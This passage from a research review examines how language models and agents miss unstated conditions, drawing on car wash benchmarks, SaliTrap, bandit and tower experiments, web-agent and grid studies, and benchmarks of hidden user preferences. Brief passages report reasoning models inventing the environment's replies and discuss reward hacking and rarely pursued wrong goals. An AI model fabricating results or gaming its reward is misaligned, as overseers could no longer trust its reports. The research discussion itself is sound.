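The broader test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts and covers more kinds of condition. A shop may be closed, a petrol station may not repair tyres, or a sofa may be too heavy to carry. Each question also contains a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method. Li and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 14 models. Average accuracy was 84.2% on the 142 basic questions where a condition applied. It was only 61.5% when something had to be physically present at the destination, compared with at least 81.7% for every other kind of condition. As in the distance experiment, stronger cues lowered accuracy more. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, average accuracy was 84.3% with the weakest and 70.0% with the strongest.

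Most models did worse on versions of the benchmark's questions with the condition removed. That would suggest that some of their earlier right answers came from a general preference for the cautious option, but Li and colleagues don't rely on this result. The rewritten questions were about ten words longer or shorter than the originals, so something other than the condition might have changed the answers. The grading was also unreliable. In a separate check, a grading model that was given the original condition marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the changed questions as wrong. When the researchers gave it only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 cases correctly.

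The researchers therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one version of a question, the user has to move a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and in the other, a lamp. Five human raters judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the right action in each version and that action differed between the two. Dropping the questions that people found unclear addresses much of the complaint about ambiguity. Ten models then chose between two options, seven times per question, and a simple program extracted their choices.

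The score works as follows. Call the option that respects the condition the cautious option, such as driving to the car wash. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses it when the condition applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses it when the condition has gone. Selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R,

and balanced accuracy, the model's average accuracy over the two versions, is

(p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

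A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. It would still score 100% on a test with only questions like the original. Claude Opus 4.6 also made the right choice every time the condition applied, but it chose the cautious option 18% of the time when the condition was absent. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. GPT-5.4 has a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81.

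Ordinary accuracy is just p_A, and it exceeds balanced accuracy by

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2.

Here p_R is how often a model applies a condition that is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is present. Ordinary accuracy therefore makes a model look better than it is when p_R is greater than 1 − p_A, which was true of all ten models.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity S | Balanced accuracy | Excess of ordinary accuracy |
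|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.03 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by ordinary accuracy but fourth by balanced accuracy. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had higher selectivity than the human raters (0.867), and the difference is well within the margin of error. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the same raters' judgements decided which questions went into the test. Still, the raters scored 96% on questions with a condition, which suggests that the 71.5% in the Rapidata survey reflected haste at least as much as ambiguity.

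Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. The models' bias towards caution may therefore be quite sensible for a user who wants practical advice. However, a model that recommends the same thing for a couch and a lamp hasn't shown that it understands what each task requires, even if it is right about the couch.

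The models still missed presence conditions more often than any others, choosing correctly in 73% of trials on those 16 scenarios. When the user wanted new tyres from a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. Their results support this for GPT-5.4, which got 47% of the presence questions right, but less clearly for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%. Models may have done better because the car wash question is famous, but one that had only memorised "drive" would do badly on the other half of each pair.

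Li and colleagues tested the models as they were in July 2026. There seem to be no published results on paired questions for models released since then, so the scores may well understate what the newest models can do.

### Requests that cannot work

Each of these questions has at least one option that works. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the whole request is impossible. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, each containing an impossible plan obscured by numbers that suggest a calculation. In one, a landscaper needs 300 kilograms of sand carried 120 metres in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. The sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another, a student asks for help with a plan to study the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam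 they took the day before yesterday.

A model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models passed less than 30% of the items, and all 12 failed the same 207 items. Models also did worse on items with more numbers in them, which fits the finding that stronger cues cause more errors. However, the items with more numbers were different from those with fewer, and may have been harder for other reasons.

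Because Wu and colleagues selected the items to make models fail, these scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, and the researchers don't claim that they do. One model wrote a candidate question and another tried to answer it. If the second model avoided the trap, the first rewrote the question to hide it better. If the second model failed and the question sounded natural enough, it could go into the benchmark after five repeat runs had confirmed the failure. Four of the 12 models in the final test had served as the answering model: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low scores are therefore partly a result of how the items were selected. Wu and colleagues also describe no items in which the plan would work, so a model that called every plan impossible would score 100%, just as a model that always answers "drive" does on unpaired questions.

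### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro comes first on one test and near the bottom on the other

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on the paired questions but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. Four models were evaluated on both tests, and their rankings were nearly reversed between the two. The last column of the table adds the cases where a model declined to those where it pointed out the problem early but carried out the plan anyway.

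| Model | Selectivity (Li and colleagues) | Pointed out the problem and declined (Wu and colleagues) | Pointed out the problem early, whether or not it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 14.4% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.843 | 23.8% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 44.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 41.2% | 62.3% |

The selection of items can't explain this result. The items were chosen to defeat particular models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't one of them, and two of the models they were chosen to defeat ranked highest.

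Part of this result comes from how SaliTrap scores responses. A response fails if it begins by warning that the sand will fall out of the funnel but then works out the number of trips anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave this kind of response on a third of the items. Some users would find it helpful, since it contains the warning they need. If an early warning were enough to pass, DeepSeek's score would rise from 14.4% to 47.6%. Its gap to Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink by about two thirds, and its gap to GPT-5.4 by a little under half.

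The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. The paired questions show the two options side by side, which suggests that there may be a reason to prefer the less obvious one. In SaliTrap, the user has already settled on a plan and wants a calculation, so the model has to question the plan without being asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems good at the first task and much worse at the second. The paired questions are a better test of whether a model can take account of an unstated condition, while SaliTrap is a better test of whether it will challenge a user who has overlooked one. Real users who have overlooked a condition don't supply a list of options that includes the right one, so this weakness matters in practice, even if SaliTrap exaggerates how often it would appear.

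### Facts that models have but don't use

A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash might lack the relevant knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and fail to use it. Researchers call the second case an elicitation failure, because the model shows the knowledge when asked in another way. Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Jo's experiments contradict this for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It told the user to walk in all 20 of Jo's runs of the bare question, but when Jo asked how the car would then get washed, it corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo admits that the follow-up question is a heavy hint, but the hint could only help if the model already knew that someone has to drive the car there.

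The paired questions give more systematic evidence. Li and colleagues added to each question a clause that stated the missing fact but not the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if the models have trouble picking out the relevant fact, which is the central difficulty in the frame problem.

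Stating facts doesn't always work, though. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a profile of the user, including that she was at home and her car was in the driveway, and the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. This is probably because the clause about the couch makes clear why the fact matters, whereas with the profile the model has to connect the car's location with the purpose of the trip on its own.

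Wu and colleagues retested four models on cases in which the models had pointed out that a plan was impossible but carried it out anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked directly whether the central claim was realistic, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. The models then answered satisfactorily in 90% to 97% of these cases. When the researchers instead kept the original request and added a hint that the plan might be impossible, three models did about as well, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered satisfactorily in only 60% of cases.

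Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. That is convincing for the cases they re-tested, but hardly surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. They didn't re-test the cases in which a model never raised an objection, where missing knowledge is a more serious possibility. Their direct questions were also all about things that don't work, so a model could pass by being sceptical about everything. The evidence for elicitation failure is good for simple physical facts about cars and couches, but weaker for the harder items in SaliTrap.

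### Whether better instructions help

If models have the knowledge, the right instructions might get them to use it. Jo tested this with the STAR method, a job interview format in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result. When told to answer in this format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 on the car wash question. The task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal first seems to have brought out the unstated condition, which the rest of the answer could then build on.

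Wu and colleagues had similar success with a simple instruction to check first whether the task was physically possible. With this instruction, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%.

Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal required, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model brought a statistically reliable gain: breaking the goal into steps improved DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.04. Half of the 12 estimates were negative. On the 500-prompt benchmark, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts it got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on the pairs, the same prompt left its accuracy almost unchanged when a condition applied, and it applied conditions that were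 absent about 5 percentage points more often.

The studies disagree partly because they could detect different things. Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues included questions where the condition was absent, so they couldn't tell whether their prompts made the models more perceptive or just more cautious. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, it over-applied conditions 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly changed. A test without matching questions that lacked the condition would have missed this. The instruction that worked best for Wu and colleagues also told the models not to continue with an impossible task, which is what their scoring rewards. Many of the failures were a warning followed by a calculation, so some of the gain may have come from leaving out the calculation.

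GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the presence questions right, and asking it to list the conditions corrected almost none of its mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve because it was already near the maximum, which is true of its average but not of these questions. Another explanation is that each response had to state the choice on its first line, so a model that doesn't reason silently beforehand had to choose before it could list anything.

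There is some evidence that this order matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the STAR instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 runs. Jo didn't test the bare question for comparison, so the newer model might have answered correctly without the instructions. But when the same instructions were part of the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics. In one run, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly noted in a full analysis that the car had to be there.

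Letting a model reason before it answers may therefore help more than any particular wording. Hay says the models that fail the car wash question are usually small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Sonar Reasoning Pro was wrong every time. Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning on their pairs. It is still unknown whether more reasoning makes a model take the condition into account or only makes it answer "drive" more often.

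## Whether models act on what they know

In the car wash experiments, a model's second answer could show that it had knowledge it hadn't used in its first. An agent often has no chance to answer again, because its choice takes effect immediately. To test whether an agent acts on what it knows, an experimenter has to record both its conclusions and its actions in a task where the two can differ.

### Working out the right button and pressing another

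*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a multi-armed bandit, a game named after the slot machine. The model sees a set of coloured buttons and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the model isn't told. A player who settles on the best button so far may never find a better one, but exploring further wastes presses on bad buttons.

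A standard solution is to give every button an upper confidence bound, or UCB, and press the one with the highest value:

UCB = x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average reward so far, n is how often the player has pressed it and t is the number of presses so far on all the buttons together. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for an untried button, so the rule tries every button once before it settles on any.

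The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the value of every button and then act on the result. They counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button highest, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. Over 64 games, 87% of the calculations were correct. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button the rule required only 21% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures of 89% for correct calculations and 64% for pressing the best button already tried.

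In one case, for example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculated values of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that the other buttons had infinite values. But it then named green as the button with the highest value and pressed it, explaining that green was "high enough to warrant another try".

Here the model drew the wrong conclusion from the right numbers and then acted on it, so "knowing" in this experiment means having written down the right numbers. A person who wrote infinity next to one button and then called 1.47 the highest value would not seem to understand the rule. The percentages may also reflect one repeated mistake more than many separate ones. The rule requires pressing an untried button as long as any remain, so a model that settles on a tried button early makes the same mistake for the rest of the game.

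The habit also depends on things that shouldn't matter. When Gemma 2 27B played with ten coloured buttons and no instruction to use the rule, it tried about 65% of them. In a version with numbered arms, it tried almost 90%. Without written reasoning, it tried only about a quarter of the coloured buttons.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payoffs that followed their own written reasoning. Both earned more, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share that model tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers say this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their evidence is indirect because they measured that gap directly only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train this way.

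Simply having the 27-billion-parameter model press every button once at the start also helped. It then played almost as well as the UCB rule, without any training. The model could use information well once it had it, but it was poor at gathering it, even when its own calculations showed that it should.

### Measuring well only when measuring is the whole job

The goal-directedness measure of Everitt and colleagues, GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀), can separate this kind of failure from a lack of skill. Nobody can directly observe R*, the performance the model would reach if it fully used its abilities, so the researchers estimated it by simulation.

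In the tower task, the model must choose two blocks that make the tallest tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a single block, over many runs, and recorded the error in each estimate. They then simulated the tower task by adding one of these recorded errors to each block's true height and stacking the two blocks that looked tallest. R* is the average over 10,000 simulated towers.

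Suppose that the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. A random pair makes a tower of 15.33 centimetres on average. If the simulation shows that a model with this measuring skill should average 16.8 centimetres, and the model's real towers average 16.1, then

GD = (16.1 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33) ≈ 0.52.

The model gained only about half of the advantage over chance that its skill allows. If it were worse at measuring, so that the simulation also gave 16.1, the same towers would get a perfect score of 1.

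A single reading of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and averaging nine readings cuts the error to a third of that. The models could take unlimited readings without penalty, yet every model took significantly fewer per block when it also had to build something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and on the tasks that involved measuring, the researchers could not be certain that these two models fell short of it.

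In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once. Three of the five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be, though the instructions didn't mention a maximum height. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements of each block, then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers. It knew how to measure properly and sometimes did so. In a run of the simpler tower task, it took ten readings, eight of them on the two most promising blocks, and built the tallest possible tower.

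One possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers guided the Gemini models through the task in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its skill allowed.

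Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from taking a tenth measurement. If so, the models were trading off the stated goal against an unstated one. That would change the explanation for their poor performance, but not how well they built the towers.

A model with limited skill can also score high on this measure if it uses that skill fully. In another task, the model had to choose two towers and then build them while the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but had very high goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than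 the others on the full task, so it scored lower.

Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. They had tried some, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Predicting what an action will do

A model that makes up a measurement treats a prediction as a result. To test directly whether agents foresee consequences, researchers could have an agent write down what it expects before every action, then compare that with what happens. Two studies from 2026 provide less direct evidence on what agents do when they have a plan or have to discover the rules.

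Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop shop nearest a given postcode and setting it as the user's home store. Human experts had marked the essential steps of each task. GPT-5 nano turned these into readable plans, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. When an agent built on GPT-5 nano received the correct plan, it completed every step in only 38.5% of cases and achieved the goal in 36.4%. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the goal in 29.2% and 17.3% of cases, respectively.

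These agents can't have failed because they lacked a plan. But a plan sets out what to achieve at each step, not which button achieves it on a particular site. The GPT-5 nano agent's actions left the page unchanged 34.2% of the time, and 32% of the web addresses it went to directly didn't lead to a working page. In 10.4% of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

Aghzal and colleagues take the actions that changed nothing as a sign that the agent poorly understood what its actions would do. An agent that could foresee the result of a click would rarely click something that does nothing, let alone four times. But misreading the page could have the same effect. The agents saw each page as a text list of its elements, so an agent might know what the search button does and still pick the wrong element. The format for entering actions also matters, since 34% of actions were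 invalid when the agent had to write out the action and its target, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list.

Before they had explored a site, agents wrote plans that matched the human steps fairly well. After a failure, an agent could revise its plan once. The revised plans were less like the human ones, but agents completed significantly more of the steps in them. The original plans were therefore probably based on wrong expectations about the site, which the agents corrected after seeing what their actions did. Some of the gain may come from having a second try.

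All three models were small and cheap, and GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand, but the 36.4% figure comes from small models reading pages as text, so we can infer little from it about the best web agents of 2026.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, gave larger models a puzzle in which the agent has to discover what some of its actions do. The agent moves around a grid, seeing only the nearest 5 × 5 squares, and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Certain tiles have effects it isn't told about. If the agent has plenty of energy, interacting with one of these tiles produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. The agent can spend energy to see further or to reveal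 hidden squares. Some of what it sees is wrong, moves occasionally fail, and conditions change every 25 steps.

The researchers ran 50 games for each size of grid. The table gives the percentage that each model won.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
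| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the order of the top three means little. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, clearly did much worse than the rest.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute many of the failures to poor strategy. Some agents committed early to a guess about how the tiles worked and didn't revise it when conditions changed. Some used too little or too much energy on gathering information. Qwen3 hardly looked around. It spent many of its early moves interacting with whatever was in front of it and used up most of its energy. This looks like a more extreme form of the greedy play in the bandit experiment, but Qwen3 also ran without its thinking mode and was instructed to output only an action. It therefore couldn't reason in writing, a limitation that had also hurt the Gemma models.

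GPT-5 mini looked around the most at the start and won in the fewest moves, averaging 23 on the smallest grid compared with 31 to 43 for the three stronger models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that it had partly inferred an unstated wish for efficiency. That is possible, but the instructions do say that actions have costs. The averages also include only the games each model won, so a model that wins fewer games may have a lower average because it wins only the easy ones.

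In a separate experiment where hidden squares were the only difficulty, GPT-5 mini revealed them more often as their share of the map grew, from never to 2.6 times per game. It also won most often when the share was highest. It may have investigated only when it was obvious that information was missing. This would be an important weakness in an agent, because the conditions nobody mentions are rarely obvious. But each win rate comes from only five games, so a single win changes it by 20 percentage points.

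The main results don't include an ideal player for comparison either. The default map contains only two keys, so the agent has to get the third from one of the unexplained tiles or a hidden square, and luck must decide some games. The study shows that capable models often gather information badly, but because the agents gave no explanations, it can't show whether an agent expected the wrong result or expected the right one and ignored it.

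### Failing the same way or a different way each time

Gemma 2 27B repeatedly failed at the bandit game in much the same way, while Gemini 1.5 Pro measured carefully in one run and carelessly in another. Consistent and erratic failures pose different safety risks. An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal may do more harm as it becomes more capable, whereas an erratic agent is more likely to cause accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of models' error is consistent and how much is erratic.

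They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual runs scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error,

is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes almost cancel out on average.

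For software tasks, the result of a run is a list with a one for each test the agent's code passed and a zero for each it failed, so the correct result is all ones. If an agent fails a test in a fraction q of its runs, that test contributes an error of q, a squared bias of q² and a variance of q(1 − q). The table applies this to three imaginary agents, each of which faces four tests and fails a quarter of them overall.

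| What the agent does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same test in every run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails one test in every run, chosen at random | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Passes everything in three runs out of four and fails everything in the fourth | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This might only reflect difficulty, since harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same problem. The longer runs were about as accurate, but a substantially larger share of their error came from variance.

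Giving a model more time to reason doesn't necessarily make it erratic. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model is having difficulty, but the researchers didn't investigate the cause.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks had mostly learned to head for the lowest point but were less good at moving towards it steadily.

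Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced systems will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results are good evidence that long runs are less repeatable in the models they tested, but weaker evidence for a conclusion about goals.

The last two rows of the table show one reason. The second agent's failures are scattered, while the third fails the same way every time it fails, yet both score 0.75. The measure depends only on how often the agent fails each test, not on whether the failures occur together. If an agent pursued a wrong goal and failed every test in one run out of a hundred, but behaved perfectly otherwise, its incoherence would be 0.99. A high score therefore can't rule out a goal that the agent pursues rarely but consistently, a case safety researchers worry about.

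A low incoherence score doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal either. In Opper's car wash test, 33 models recommended walking in all ten runs, so their answers had an incoherence of 0. The short distance explains their answers better than a goal of keeping the car dirty does.

Hägele and colleagues raise another limitation. Bias can arise because a model hasn't fully learned what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded something other than what people intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that when developers specify the reward badly, this kind would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets better at earning the wrong reward. They see this as a reason for more research on reward hacking. Their results are therefore not very reassuring about agents rewarded for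 winning a person's approval or passing a set of tests.

The distinction is still useful to anyone deciding how to deal with an unreliable agent, because repetition reduces only one kind of error. Averaging several answers from o4-mini to each science question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Asking again won't help with a model that always recommends walking. Even where repetition would help, it can't undo a payment the agent has already sent, but the agent could draft several plans and compare them before it acts.

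## Benchmarks of unspoken wishes and changing context

Comparing several plans won't help an agent that has misunderstood what its user wants. Most real requests leave something out, and people add or change details as they go. Some benchmarks give the agent an incomplete request and let it ask questions. Others give it the request in pieces, or have it help a customer while following a company's rules. In nearly all of them, another language model plays the user.

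### Asking for what the user left out

*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) deals with requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. In one example, someone at a medical appointment asks for Do Not Disturb. Completely silencing the phone would follow the request, but the user may still want to receive calls from emergency contacts. The agent could infer this or ask. *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, calls a hidden requirement recoverable if the agent could work it out from earlier sessions or files, or learn it by asking a focused question.

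*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents ask about preferences that a user hasn't stated. GPT-4o simulates a traveller who gives only the outline of a trip and holds back preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The agent can search a database, write to the traveller or choose an option. If it asks about a relevant topic, the traveller reveals a preference, but only indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions a tightly packed schedule. The agent earns 1 for the best option, 0.8 for any other option that meets every preference and 0 for the rest.

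GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.33. For each part of a trip, the database seems to hold one best option, three other correct ones, ten wrong ones and five irrelevant ones, so a random pick would earn about (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 19 ≈ 0.18. The agents did ask questions, but only 24% to 29% of the three best models' messages to the traveller drew out a preference. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the largest share of preferences by asking, at only 26%.

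Learning more of the preferences didn't reliably lead to better choices either. When Qian and colleagues let agents suggest several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, though it learned just 15% of the preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 learned 42% and scored 0.61. GPT-4o probably succeeded by offering enough options to include a good one. This approach would suit a traveller who likes to browse but not one who wants the agent to book the trip.

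These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar weakness when they shop for a user. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements visible in the shopper's request, but only 70.9% of those it had to learn by asking. Agents that asked early nearly always finished the task, but they did no better on hidden requirements. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements had no such effect, so the number of requirements alone doesn't explain the drop.

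In software, researchers often create incomplete requests by removing details from complete ones. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. The two versions of each report differ only in the missing information, which allows a fair comparison. But naturally vague reports contain more code snippets, error messages and links than the artificial ones. Agents can often follow those clues without asking the user, so tests with artificial reports may overestimate how much agents depend on the user.

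A good question has to be about something that matters, and the user has to be able to answer it. A customer may know what a program should do but not how the server is configured. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines both conditions. It uses 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate how much each kind of information contributes to success, measured by the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding one kind of information over all the combinations of the others that the agent might already have.

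Two benchmarks from October 2026 come closer to commercial work. *FDE-Bench* (2026) separates questions that touch on a hidden requirement from those that would uncover it. Suppose a manager has to approve every large invoice. "How do you handle invoices?" is on the right topic, but "Does anyone have to approve large invoices?" would get the client to state the rule. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra identified what the client needed from the original request and the later conversation between client and freelancer. The agent under test sees only an incomplete request and can question a simulated client that has the missing details. Acceptance tests then check the finished software.

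If every task is missing something, an agent that always asks questions will seem to notice what is missing, just as a model that always answers "drive" will seem to understand unpaired car wash questions. *Ambig-SWE* at least includes the complete version of each report, so researchers can see when an agent asks needless questions.

### When the request arrives in pieces

Users often supply missing details over several messages, even when the model doesn't ask for them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into series of messages to imitate this. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before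 Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, his target and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it knows the speed and the target will say 3 hours, then have to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. Every model did worse on every kind when the instructions came in pieces over several messages, with an average drop of 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instructions into two pieces was enough to lower performance.

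Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, scored the results from 0 to 100, and defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that models in a long conversation lose much more reliability than aptitude.

This result is partly due to how aptitude and unreliability are defined. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer is either right or wrong, so every score is 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in three of the ten, its aptitude is still 100, because the 90th percentile falls among the successes, but its unreliability rises to 100. Separating the two measures does show that a conversation rarely makes a task impossible for a model, but a model with high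 aptitude can still fail most of the time.

One cause seems to be that models answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. When a final message repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of earlier replies by replaying nearly 3,000 finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Average scores rose by 22 percentage points on tasks that require calls to software tools but fell by 13 points on coding tasks, probably because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. Across the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures, so deleting a model's earlier replies is a poor general remedy.

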